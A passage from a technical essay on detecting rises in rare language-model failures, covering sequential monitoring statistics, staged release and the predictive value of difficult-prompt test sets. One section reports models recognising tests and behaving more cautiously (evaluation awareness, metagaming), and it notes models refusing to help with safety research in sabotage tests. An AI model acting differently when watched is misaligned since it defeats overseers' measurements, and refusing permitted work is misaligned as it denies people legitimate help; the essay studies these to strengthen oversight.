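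A serious weakness of using the update itself as the direction for amplification is that most updates have other purposes. If the update changed the failure rate fivefold, raising the rate from one in 10,000 to one in ten takes about 4.3 steps along the path, assuming the line stays straight. If the update changed it by 20%, this takes 38 steps, and the line is unlikely to stay straight that far. If the update had no effect on the failure, amplification won't make it more common. ALE then gives no estimate, so the developer can't tell a harmless update from one that the method can't measure. Steering avoids this because its direction comes from examples of the failure, but it relies on importance sampling, so it is more likely to miss some kinds of failure.

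It is also unclear how well these methods work on deployed models. The experiments on responses used fairly small open models and mostly short answers, and ALE's code expressions were at most 48 tokens long. Importance weights multiply over every token. If an altered model's probabilities differed from the original's by 5% at each token, always in the same direction, the weight would be about 17,000 after 200 tokens. A modern model may write thousands of tokens of private reasoning before it answers, and an agent may take hundreds of actions. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their formula to reasoning and multi-turn conversations, but they haven't tested it. Outside auditors would also need the model's token probabilities, and steering would require access to its parameters. Companies with closed models rarely provide either.

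The evidence for amplification is weakest at the failure rates where it would save the most responses. A direct comparison is already practical at one failure in 1,000 responses, so amplification helps little there. At one in 100,000, researchers who want to check an amplified estimate have to collect about as many responses as a direct comparison would need.

A developer can still use amplification to decide which failures are worth counting directly. If earlier counts have already established the old version's rate, the developer can confirm a fivefold rise by sampling ordinary responses from the new version only, which takes less than a quarter as many responses as comparing both versions from scratch. The developer would have to do this only for the few violations whose amplified estimate had changed.

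## The case for monitoring after release

Real use produces more ordinary responses than any test. If a service answers a million messages a day, a model that fails once in 100,000 responses fails about ten times a day, and a fivefold rise brings that to about 50. To monitor the service, developers label a random sample of real responses as they arrive and raise an alarm when failures become too frequent. They don't have to predict what users will send or imitate the live product. Imitating the product caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's simulations.

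Monitoring has no fixed sample size, so two averages describe it better than power and a 5% false-alarm rate. The average run length is the average number of responses between false alarms while the violation rate stays the same. The detection delay is the average number of responses between a rise in that rate and the alarm. A more sensitive alarm shortens both, so the developer has to trade faster detection against more frequent false alarms.

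### Why a daily significance test raises false alarms

Suppose the developer labels 1,000 responses a day and knows that the old failure rate is one in 1,000. The smallest daily count that is significant at the 5% level is four failures. If the rate hasn't changed, four or more failures still occur on 1.9% of days, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 44% in 30 days (1 − 0.981^30) and 99.9% in a year.

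Testing the running total each day still increases the risk of a false alarm with every test. The risk grows more slowly than when each day's data is tested separately, because successive totals share most of their data. For normally distributed data, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on one look has a rate of about 14% over five equally spaced looks and 25% over 20.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix often repeated one-time tests in this way, hoping to catch faults early. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, examined this practice on streams of language-model evaluations in which nothing had changed. A rolling-window test repeated at every new observation raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

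### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, allows a look after every response. It keeps a running score, which is the logarithm of how much more probable the results so far are at the new rate than at the old one. For rates of 0.001 and 0.005:

- each failure adds ln(0.005/0.001) = ln 5 = 1.61
- each clean response adds ln(0.995/0.999) = −0.0040

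One failure therefore offsets about 400 clean responses. The developer concludes that the rate has risen if the score reaches ln[(1 − β)/α], and that it hasn't if the score falls to ln[β/(1 − α)]. α is the accepted chance of a false alarm, and β is the accepted chance of missing a real rise. With α at 2.5% and β at 20%, the limits are 3.47 and −1.58.

The test then needs about 720 responses on average if the rate has risen and 630 if it hasn't. A test with a fixed sample size, against the same known old rate, needs 1,350 for the same power. The first test needs fewer on average because it stops early when the results are clear, though some runs will last much longer than average. The actual false-alarm rate is about 1.5%, because the failure that pushes the score over the upper limit usually pushes it well past.

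### Page's cumulative sum

Wald's test assumes that the violation rate is either high from the start or never rises. After release, the rate can rise at any time, for example when the developer changes the system prompt. If the developer removed the test's lower limit, the score would fall by about 2.4 for every 1,000 responses at the old rate. After 10,000 such responses it would be near −24, and if the rate then rose fivefold, the score would take about 5,900 more responses to return to zero.

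In 1954, E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which never lets the score fall below zero:

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + score of response *n*)

The developer raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. Here is a short trace with a threshold of 5:

| Failure at response | Clean responses since the last failure | Score just before | Score just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 149 | 0 | 1.61 |
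| 700 | 549 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 820 | 119 | 1.13 | 2.74 |
| 1,010 | 189 | 1.98 | 3.59 |
| 1,130 | 119 | 3.12 | 4.72 |
| 1,260 | 129 | 4.21 | 5.82 (alarm) |

The long gap before the second failure cancels the effect of the first. The next four failures come close enough together to trigger the alarm. Roughly, this threshold triggers an alarm for four failures within 360 responses or five within 760.

Treating failures as a Poisson process gives the two averages for any threshold:

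| Threshold | Fewest failures that can cause an alarm | Average responses between false alarms | Average delay after a fivefold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11,600 | 640 |
| 5 | 4 | 104,000 | 1,140 |
| 7 | 5 | 780,000 | 1,640 |

The delays are for the worst case, in which the score is at zero when the rate rises. Adding 2 to the threshold makes false alarms seven to nine times rarer and adds only about 500 responses to the delay. At 1,000 labelled responses a day, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every 104 days and detects a fivefold rise in little more than a day. The daily rule of four or more failures is worse on both measures, with a false alarm every 53 days and a delay of about 1,360 responses, or 1.4 days.

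*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) explains that if the old and new failure rates are both known, no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. But the new rate is rarely known in advance. A CUSUM designed for a fivefold rise takes about 8,900 responses to detect a doubling, because at two failures per 1,000 its score still tends to fall. A developer who also wants to detect doublings quickly can run a second CUSUM designed for them.

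Most developers track many kinds of violation. Twenty independent CUSUMs with a threshold of 5, all tracking violations with the same rate before any change, would together give a false alarm about every five days. Raising each threshold to 8 would restore the interval to about 104 days, the same as for a single CUSUM with a threshold of 5, but would add about 740 responses to each detection delay.

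### Charts of responses between failures

An older way to monitor rare defects in factories is to plot the number of good items between one defect and the next. The average gap between failures is 1,000 responses at the old rate and 200 after a fivefold rise. The simplest chart raises an alarm when a single gap is too short. With a limit of ten responses, it raises a false alarm about every 100,000 responses, about as often as the CUSUM with a threshold of 5. But it takes about 4,100 responses to detect the fivefold rise, compared with 1,140 for the CUSUM, because it uses only the latest gap.

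A CUSUM can also use the gaps. A failure after *g* clean responses changes the score by 1.61 − 0.004*g*, and the score again can't fall below zero. Reynolds and Stoumbos show that a CUSUM on the gaps is equivalent to one on the individual responses, and that both detect a rise in the failure rate substantially faster than charts of failures per batch. With gaps, the developer only has to update the chart when a failure occurs.

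Crowder's *An introduction to the Bernoulli CUSUM* describes monitoring designs that give a signal after two, three or four electronic components fail within a moving window. When applied to old production records, the method suggested a problem that may have been present earlier, and the manufacturer then used it on current production. An engineer can easily check such a rule by hand, which helps when someone must decide quickly whether to withdraw a model.

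### Tests that stay valid at every look

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the developer can check as often as they like. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the failure rate has risen, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't. In the running example, each failure multiplies the wealth by 5 and each clean response multiplies it by 0.996. If the rate is still one in 1,000, the expected wealth stays at 1, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to one in 20. If the developer raises an alarm at 20, the chance of a false alarm over the model's whole life is therefore at most 5%.

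If the rate is high from the start, the alarm comes after 740 to 1,140 responses on average. The drawback of the lifetime guarantee is a longer delay when the rise comes late. This e-process is Wald's score without a lower limit, so a long good record takes it far below zero, and it has to climb back before it can trigger an alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) derives a similar delay for a monitor of whether a model's stated probabilities are accurate. The longer that monitor runs before a change, the more observations it may need afterwards before the evidence starts to grow.

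The CUSUM avoids this by returning to zero, but it is then certain to raise a false alarm eventually, and the developer can control only the average run length. Shin and colleagues combine the two ideas in an e-detector, which in effect starts a new e-process at every observation. If the developer raises an alarm when the detector reaches *A*, the average run length is at least *A*. This guarantee holds even if the responses aren't independent or the distribution of the scores is unknown.

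For a CUSUM, this guarantee is very cautious. A score threshold of 5 corresponds to an *A* of 148, so the guaranteed average run length is 148 responses, while the calculated one is 104,000. Guaranteeing 104,000 would take a score threshold of about 11.6 and increase the average delay from 1,140 responses to about 2,760. The guarantee is much less cautious for the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence for every possible starting point instead of keeping only the strongest. Its average run length in this example is between *A* and about 5*A*. A developer with independent responses and a known old rate is better off calculating the threshold, but the guarantee is worth the longer delay when that calculation isn't possible.

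Confidence sequences apply the same idea to estimates. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Lindon and colleagues use them for whole distributions. At 3,000 observations, their band is about twice as wide as the corresponding band for a single look at the data, so matching that width takes roughly four times as many observations.

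### The record in vaccine surveillance

Health agencies have monitored rare harms after release for years. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US programme that uses health records, chose sequential tests because its data arrived weekly. It developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which doesn't need a new rate chosen in advance. If μ events were expected at the old rate and *k* have occurred, the score is:

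*k* ln(*k*/μ) − (*k* − μ)

The score is zero when *k* is no larger than μ. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that analysts calculate the critical value before surveillance begins, using the accepted false-alarm rate, the number of looks and the expected sample size at each look.

MaxSPRT has passed at least one realistic test. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* tested it on six years of records from about eight million insured people. It detected the known harm for four of five drugs and gave no signal for either of two drugs included as negative controls, though two controls are too few to judge reliably how often it raises false alarms. The method is still in use, and *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* applied it to monthly data.

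Silva and Kulldorff advise collecting data as often as possible and testing whenever new data arrive. In *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, Kulldorff and Silva refine this by requiring a minimum number of events before any alarm. At the same overall false-alarm rate, this can increase power and shorten the average time to a signal, because very early events produce extreme scores. One failure in the first ten responses, when 0.01 were expected, scores 3.6, about the same as ten failures when 3.7 were expected. Ignoring such early chance results allows a lower critical value for all later tests.

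### Staged release

A developer can limit the harm by first giving the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users while the others keep the old one. Software engineers call this a canary test. Lindon and colleagues describe two at Netflix. One took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly, and the other took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped playback. Netflix's earlier one-time tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

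Those speeds depended on a huge number of events. The Netflix test compares the whole distribution of gaps between events in the two groups and assumes little about its shape. In the running example, by its formula, the test would need about 56 failures from the old version and 280 from the new at the 5% level, or 56,000 responses from each.

A sequential form of the conditional test needs fewer responses on average than a fixed-size test. With equal samples from both model versions, the new version should produce half of the failures if nothing has changed and five-sixths after a fivefold rise. Each failure from the new version multiplies the evidence for a rise by (5/6)/(1/2), or 5/3, and each failure from the old version multiplies it by 1/3. Responses without failures leave it unchanged. If the alarm threshold is 20, the test detects a fivefold rise after an average of 2,100 to 2,400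 responses per version, compared with about 3,100 for a fixed two-sided test with 80% power.

This comparison doesn't need the old rate. Like replaying the same conversations through both versions, it also keeps a change in traffic from being mistaken for a change in the model. Lindon and colleagues recommend considering this general kind of comparison for events that arrive slowly, because usage patterns are likely to change during a long test.

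*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies a related betting test to two versions of a language model. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a small neural network learns from past results how to bet on the next ones. When failures are yes-or-no and the failure rate rises fivefold, the best bet has the same multipliers of 5/3 and 1/3, though the network first has to learn it. The test also has a tolerance setting that lets small changes pass.

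The researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and measured the toxicity of their responses. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it detected more heavily altered ones sooner. Its false-positive rate stayed below 5%. This is good evidence for the method, but toxicity scores vary continuously, and the prompts came from a collection designed to study toxic output. Each response therefore provided far more information than a pass-or-fail result would for a violation that occurs once in 1,000 responses.

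### Monitoring language models in use

The closest published comparison of alarm methods for language-model products is Li's. It tracks a judge instead of the product. The judge repeatedly rescores a fixed set of answers with human labels, so any drift in the gap between its scores and the labels must come from the judge. (Without such a check, a silent update to the judge can look like a change in the model.)

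Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model. An e-process detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the second, while a calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of the CUSUM, detected it in 8% and 40%. The e-process raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams on both datasets. It was still slow, with a median delay of 498 items on the first dataset, where streams were 1,200 items long. These results come from average scores on a short stream with an early change, which suits an e-process. They don't show that it would beat a CUSUM on rare failures after months of good behaviour.

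Li also found that when quality fell on only one topic, a monitor of the pooled scores never detected a mild decline, while separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same labelling budget. A violation that becomes common in one kind of conversation could be just as hard to detect from the overall rate. But each separate monitor needs a higher threshold and covers only some of the failures.

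*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studied a different task, stopping an individual response or conversation as it goes wrong. A simple cut-off on a safety classifier's score did about as well as more elaborate sequential tests and usually raised the alarm earlier. The choice of classifier mattered more than the method, as one trained for the task caught nearly all the harmful responses, while a general-purpose one caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in another dataset. Filters like these can reduce the harm from each failure, but they don't show whether failures are becoming more common.

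### What monitoring can't avoid

#### Harm before the alarm

In the running example, the alarm comes about 1,140 labelled responses after the failure rate rises. Over that many responses, the new version produces about 4.6 more failures than the old one would have. If the developer labels every response, those are the only extra failures users meet before the alarm. If the developer labels one in 1,000, users meet about 4,600. Giving the new version to only 1% of users, while labelling the same number of its responses each day, cuts this to about 46.

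An extra 46 failures may be acceptable if the answers are rude or misleading, but an alarm based on failures comes too late for a violation that could cause a disaster the first time. Rarer violations also take proportionally longer to detect. If the rates are one and five in 100,000, the same CUSUM needs about 114,000 labelled responses, and a small trial group may not produce that many before the developer wants to release the model to everyone.

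#### An uncertain old rate

A CUSUM is sensitive to errors in the old rate. If that rate is estimated at one in 1,000 from 30 failures, the true rate could be 1.4 in 1,000. False alarms would then come every 29,000 responses instead of every 104,000. *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) develops a version of MaxSPRT that allows for uncertainty in the expected count.

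That correction accounts for sampling error but not for a change in how failures are recorded. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial in which an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its successor, contrary to studies done before licensing. The analysts found that recorded seizure rates had been changing, most likely because data collection had improved. A developer who improves the judge or starts reading more of each conversation could likewise make the failure rate appear to change. The best protection is a control group on the old version, labelled at the same time, but developers usually want to retire the old version once the new one is fully released.

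#### Only labelled responses count

If a developer labels only 1,000 responses a day, having a billion responses a day doesn't shorten the delay in detecting a change. Automatic labels can help. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a language model. In tests on question answering, this significantly shortened the time to an alarm, and more accurate labelling models gave tighter bounds on the monitored model's error. The false alarm rate stayed below the 15% target. However, errors in those tests were much more common than most value violations. If violations occur in one response in 1,000, the labelling model's mistakes could easily outnumber them.

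Labels also have to stay fixed once the developer has used them. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests in medicine usually assume that past data won't change. If reviewers later reverse some labels, the stated false-alarm rate may no longer hold.

#### Bursts of dependent failures

If the developer labels whole conversations, a single conversation can trigger an alarm. For example, a conversation with four failures in 30 responses raises the score by about 6.3, past the threshold of 5, even though all four failures may have the same cause. The simplest remedy is to label one randomly chosen response from each conversation and limit how many conversations come from the same user.

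A guarantee that holds no matter how often the data are checked doesn't remove this problem, because it still depends on assumptions about what the data look like when nothing is wrong. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) studied models that keep adapting while they run and use a statistical test to monitor themselves. The models' results violate the test's assumption that order doesn't matter. Both CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts e-detectors raised alarms in all 405 runs that should have been clean, even with a threshold of 100,000. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), CUSUM thresholds set on one model's dialogues didn't transfer to other models. A developer should therefore replay stored traffic from a period without known changes and count the false alarms before trusting any threshold.

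If a new jailbreak spreads online, thousands of people may try it on the same day and cause a burst of violations. The alarm is still useful because users are encountering more failures. Replaying a sample of those prompts through the old version would show whether the update caused the increase.

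## Whether results on difficult prompts predict what happens in use

Monitoring detects a rise in failures only after users have encountered some of the extra ones. The easiest warning to get before release is a rise in failures on difficult prompts. Advocates of enriched test sets expect such a rise to carry over to ordinary use, because a model that has become easier to provoke has probably become worse in general. Advocates of representative traffic say it doesn't reliably carry over, because an update can make a model worse on the prompts testers collect but better on those users send.

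A test set enriched with difficult prompts gives the right ratio of violation rates before and after an update if the update multiplies every prompt's risk by the same factor. Otherwise, the ratio may be badly wrong. Kaur points out that even a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless some assumption links the test prompts to real ones. All the failures could occur on a kind of prompt that makes up most real traffic but almost never appears in the test. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial measures a substitute for survival, such as a blood test result. The substitute supports claims about survival only if it predicts survival in the patients concerned.

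### OpenAI's 27 comparisons

Williams and colleagues compared replayed traffic with Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI reports in its system cards. The test uses real users' prompts that had previously made a model misbehave, and it covers nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three successive updates, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, this gives 27 changes in a real failure rate. The researchers checked whether each method had predicted the direction of each change. The last two rows of the table below count the results again without extremism, for reasons explained after the table.

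| Changes in the real rate | Number | Replayed traffic right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All, without extremism | 24 | 17 | 16 |
| At least 1.5-fold, without extremism | 10 | 9 | 7 |

Three of the 27 cases show how the predictions went wrong:

| Violation and update | Challenging Prompts, share failing | Replayed traffic, per 100,000 | Real use, per 100,000 |
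|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0.1 → 2.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 11.4% → 16.3% | 27.9 → 21.3 | 31.0 → 23.6 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 | 53.0 → 88.7 |

On extremism, all four models scored 0.0% on Challenging Prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Williams and colleagues counted these ties as errors. That is fair in that a developer would have received no warning, but failing to register a change is different from predicting one in the wrong direction. The scores are probably all zero because newer models refuse everything in a set built from old failures, while still failing on requests that nobody has collected. The rise in the table is also poorly measured, since 2.0 per 100,000 is only about four cases in a sample of 200,000 responses. A later rise from 0.8 to 4.6 per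 100,000, after the update to GPT-5.4, is better measured because that sample had about 700,000 responses.

For non-violent wrongdoing (help with crimes that don't involve physical violence), the failure rate rose on Challenging Prompts but fell in real use. The update may have made the model laxer with difficult requests and stricter with plain ones. The fall in real use could also be chance. With about 200,000 responses from each version, the rates correspond to roughly 62 failures before the update and 47 after, and the conditional test gives a p-value of about 0.18.

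Sexual content failures rose from roughly 106 to 177, which is too large an increase to be chance, while both methods predicted a fall. The simulated rate was much higher on GPT-5.2's own traffic, which suggests that users had started asking for different things. If so, GPT-5.2 may have behaved better on the old requests, as both methods predicted, and no test on those requests could have forecast the rise.

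#### Reading the results from the test to the outcome

Before release, a developer has only the test score from which to predict the real failure rate. Leaving out extremism, failures on Challenging Prompts rose in 14 cases, and the real rate then rose in nine of them. It rose in six of the seven cases where test failures had risen at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the seven with smaller rises. A large rise on difficult prompts was therefore a fairly good warning, which supports the advocates of enriched sets, although the number of cases is very small.

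Reassuring results on Challenging Prompts were less dependable. Failures on these prompts fell by at least 1.5-fold in ten cases, and the failure rate in real use fell in seven of those. The rate in real use rose by at least 1.5-fold in eight cases, including extremism. Failures also increased on Challenging Prompts in five of those eight cases and on replayed traffic in seven.

The size of a change on difficult prompts is a poor predictor of its size in use. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, hateful responses fell 7.6-fold on Challenging Prompts and 2.1-fold in real use. In the next update, they rose 2.7-fold on Challenging Prompts and 2.2-fold in real use.

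Williams and colleagues also tried to convert the scores into deployment rates. For each violation, they fitted a line relating the logarithm of the score to the logarithm of the real rate in the three older models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. By the published figures, the median error over the nine categories was about 1.9-fold, compared with 1.5-fold for replayed traffic and 1.4-fold for reusing GPT-5.2's rate. The worst errors came from scores of zero. For example, the score for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to 0.0%, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. Some of these errors probably come from the crude conversion, which fits a line to only three points, rather than from the prompts.

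The researchers had registered the hypothesis that replayed traffic would forecast these rates better. It did so in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047. However, they had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they say that the result shouldn't count as confirmation. (The correction hurt their own method. Before it, the p-value was 0.006.)

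### How strong this evidence is

The scores of 12 of 13 for replayed traffic and 7 of 13 for the other method are weaker evidence for replayed traffic than they appear to be. Both methods predicted the same changes, so only the cases where one was right and the other wrong help show which is better. There are five such cases among the 13 large changes, and all five favour replayed traffic (two-sided p = 0.063), but three of them are the extremism ties. Over all 27 changes, the split is six to two in favour of replayed traffic (p = 0.29).

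These p-values also assume that the changes are independent, which they aren't. On Challenging Prompts, all eight categories other than extremism got worse in the first update and improved in the second. Replayed traffic predicted an improvement in all nine categories for the second update. Each update seems to have shifted the model's general strictness, so the evidence is equivalent to somewhere between three and 27 independent observations.

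Many of the smaller changes are close to zero. For example, self-harm failures went from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 in the first update, or about 11 cases in each sample, and both methods were marked wrong for predicting a rise. This is a good reason to concentrate on the large changes, though the 1.5-fold cut-off isn't in the researchers' registered hypotheses.

The developers of the replay method ran the comparison, using one company's models and one company's test set. That set, Challenging Prompts, is a weak representative of its kind, because a set built from past failures shows improvements better than new weaknesses. The comparison used raw scores from the set, without weighting them by how often each kind of request occurs or adding ordinary prompts to cover the rest of traffic. It is therefore evidence against reading a raw score as a forecast, but it doesn't test the weighted estimates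 that advocates of enriched sets recommend.

Sheahan and Carroll report evidence that results on difficult prompts can predict what happens in use. They ranked models by how often a judge found any fault in their responses to 10,000 WildChat conversations. They compared this ranking with one based on published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations meant to provoke serious misconduct. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

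Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a broad tendency that also governs serious misconduct, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. Either way, ranking models from several companies and generations is much easier than deciding whether one violation has become more common between consecutive versions. Both measures followed a similar trend over time, so release dates may account for part of the agreement. When the researchers ranked five OpenAI models on one violation at a time, the rankings from WildChat and from real use had an average correlation of only 0.57, even though the WildChat prompts were a random sample of ordinary conversations.

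### Models that recognise a test

Results on difficult prompts could mislead even if the prompts covered the right requests, because a model may recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A detector, which was GPT-5.2 in a fresh session, classified complete runs as tests or real use. One monitor searched the model's private reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another searched for "metagaming", or reasoning about how its work would be checked or scored.

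| Source of the runs | Detector calls it a test | Reasoning states that it is a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of ability (four sets) | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The detector relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Its false alarms in real use mostly involved people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Almost all of the 26.8% comes from one of 15 scheming tests, where 43.7% of runs contained such a statement. In eight of the other tests, no runs did. These averages therefore depend heavily on which tests a developer runs.

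The tests in the table don't include Challenging Prompts. Those prompts came from real users, so models may recognise them as tests less often. Evaluation awareness is a plausible reason why results on difficult prompts could be misleading in general, but nobody has shown that it caused the errors in the 27 comparisons.

#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) examined whether Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, responds differently when its reasoning mentions a test. They sampled 500 responses to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they made the model mention testing most often. It refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it guessed that the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it guessed that the user was testing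 its safety. Some of this gap must come from the requests themselves, since the most blatant ones probably make the model more likely both to mention a test and to refuse.

Zhuang and Aranguri took model reasoning that didn't mention a test and replaced one sentence with a remark about being tested. Compliance differed by 21.9 percentage points between a remark about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. So what a model suspects a test is for can affect its behaviour. The paper concludes that models refuse less when they think about being tested for ability than for safety, but its description of the individual remarks implies the opposite. The direction of the effect is therefore less certain than its existence.

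Other researchers alter the model's internal state. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when the model's awareness of being evaluated was removed and less common when it was added. The talk also described an experiment from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

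Such experiments may exaggerate the role of awareness, because the same intervention can weaken refusal directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found the 5,000 units in each model whose activity was most closely tied to remarks about testing, and held them at the average level they had when the model wasn't making such remarks. This nearly eliminated the remarks. In QwQ-32B, another open-weight model, it also reduced refusals, but the loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of that reduction. About half came from the units' direct contribution to refusal. An increase in misbehavior after such an intervention therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less aware of being tested.

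Developers also can't easily tell when a model is aware that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations in six open-weight models. The correlation between those signals and the models' explicit remarks about being tested was always below 0.19. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, although it examined behaviour in depth in only one model.

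Recognising a test therefore changes how some models behave, usually making them more cautious, but nobody has measured the size of this effect well. When evaluating an update, the size matters less than whether it is the same in both versions. Suppose a model fails on 20% of difficult prompts when it takes them for ordinary requests and on 5% when it takes them for tests. If the old version takes 10% of the prompts for tests, it fails on 18.5% overall. The update raises both failure rates by half, to 30% and 7.5%, but the new version takes 80% of the prompts for tests, so it fails on only 12% overall. The measured failure rate falls by about a third, while users, whose requests the model rarely takes for tests, meet 50% more failures.

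Model versions differ in how often they show awareness of being tested. Feng and colleagues compared three training stages of OLMo 3, an open model, and found that remarks about testing became much more common after the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In tests of coding assistants, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) saw less unprompted awareness in a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 than in Claude Sonnet 4.5, though both could tell tests from real use when asked. More realistic tests should help. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was.

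### Failures that no traffic sample contains

Advocates of enriched sets can accept all this and reply that the sets are mainly meant to find severe failures too rare to appear in any realistic sample of traffic, not to forecast the deployment rate. Suppose one message in a million asks for help with a serious attack, and an update raises the model's compliance with such requests from 1% to 5%. The deployment rate rises from one in 100 million to five in 100 million. Detecting that change would take roughly 300 million responses from each version on representative traffic, but about 280 from each on prompts that ask for this kind of help.

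The rise would matter even if the deployment rate stayed very low, because a single success could do great harm and attackers who learn that such requests work can send more of them. Williams and colleagues agree that difficult prompts are still crucial for this purpose.

Some severe failures occur only in situations that never arise in users' conversations. In coding-assistant tests, UK AISI checked whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to help with the research, which UK AISI hadn't set out to test.

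The reply still depends on the testers' prompts resembling real attacks. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries. By a standard measure of shared vocabulary, the collections' prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. This shows that the collections don't represent ordinary use, though their creators never meant them to. The prompts may still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

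### A study that could settle the disagreement

A decisive study would draw difficult prompts from logged conversations with known chances of selection, so that the same responses give both a raw score and a weighted estimate. Before each release, the developer would record three predictions of the rate ratio for every violation, based on the raw score, the weighted estimate with its group of ordinary prompts, and replayed traffic. After release, a random share of users would keep the old version, and the same judge would label both groups' responses. Without that control group, a change in what users ask for can look like a failed prediction, as probably happened with sexual content. People with no stake in any of the methods should score the predictions and decide in advance how to treat a tie.

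Such a study would also have to be much larger than OpenAI's. Suppose one method correctly predicts the direction of 90% of large changes and the other 70%, and in 5% of cases only the worse method is right. It would need about 60 independent changes to detect this difference with 80% power. OpenAI's study had 13 changes, from three updates. Because the rates of different violations tend to rise or fall together within an update, the new study would need dozens of updates, so several companies would probably have to pool their results.

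The developer could measure the effect of evaluation awareness by giving each difficult request to both versions twice, once in its original conversation and once in the usual test format. If the rate ratio differs between the two formats, the test format is distorting the comparison.

Such a study could validate difficult prompts only for violations common enough to count in real use. For a failure that occurs once in 100 million responses, a developer would still have to assume that the relationship found for more common violations holds.

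## Whether failure labels can be trusted when failures are rare

Even a study of that kind would only count the responses that a judge flags, and a judge can miss real failures or flag clean responses. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean responses it flags. When failures are rare, nearly all responses are clean, so even a very low false-positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

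### How a good judge hides a fivefold rise

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Here are the expected results for 100,000 responses from each version in the running example:

| Version | Real failures | Real failures flagged | Clean responses flagged | Flag rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 90 | 500 | 0.59% | 15% |
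| New | 500 | 450 | 498 | 0.95% | 47% |

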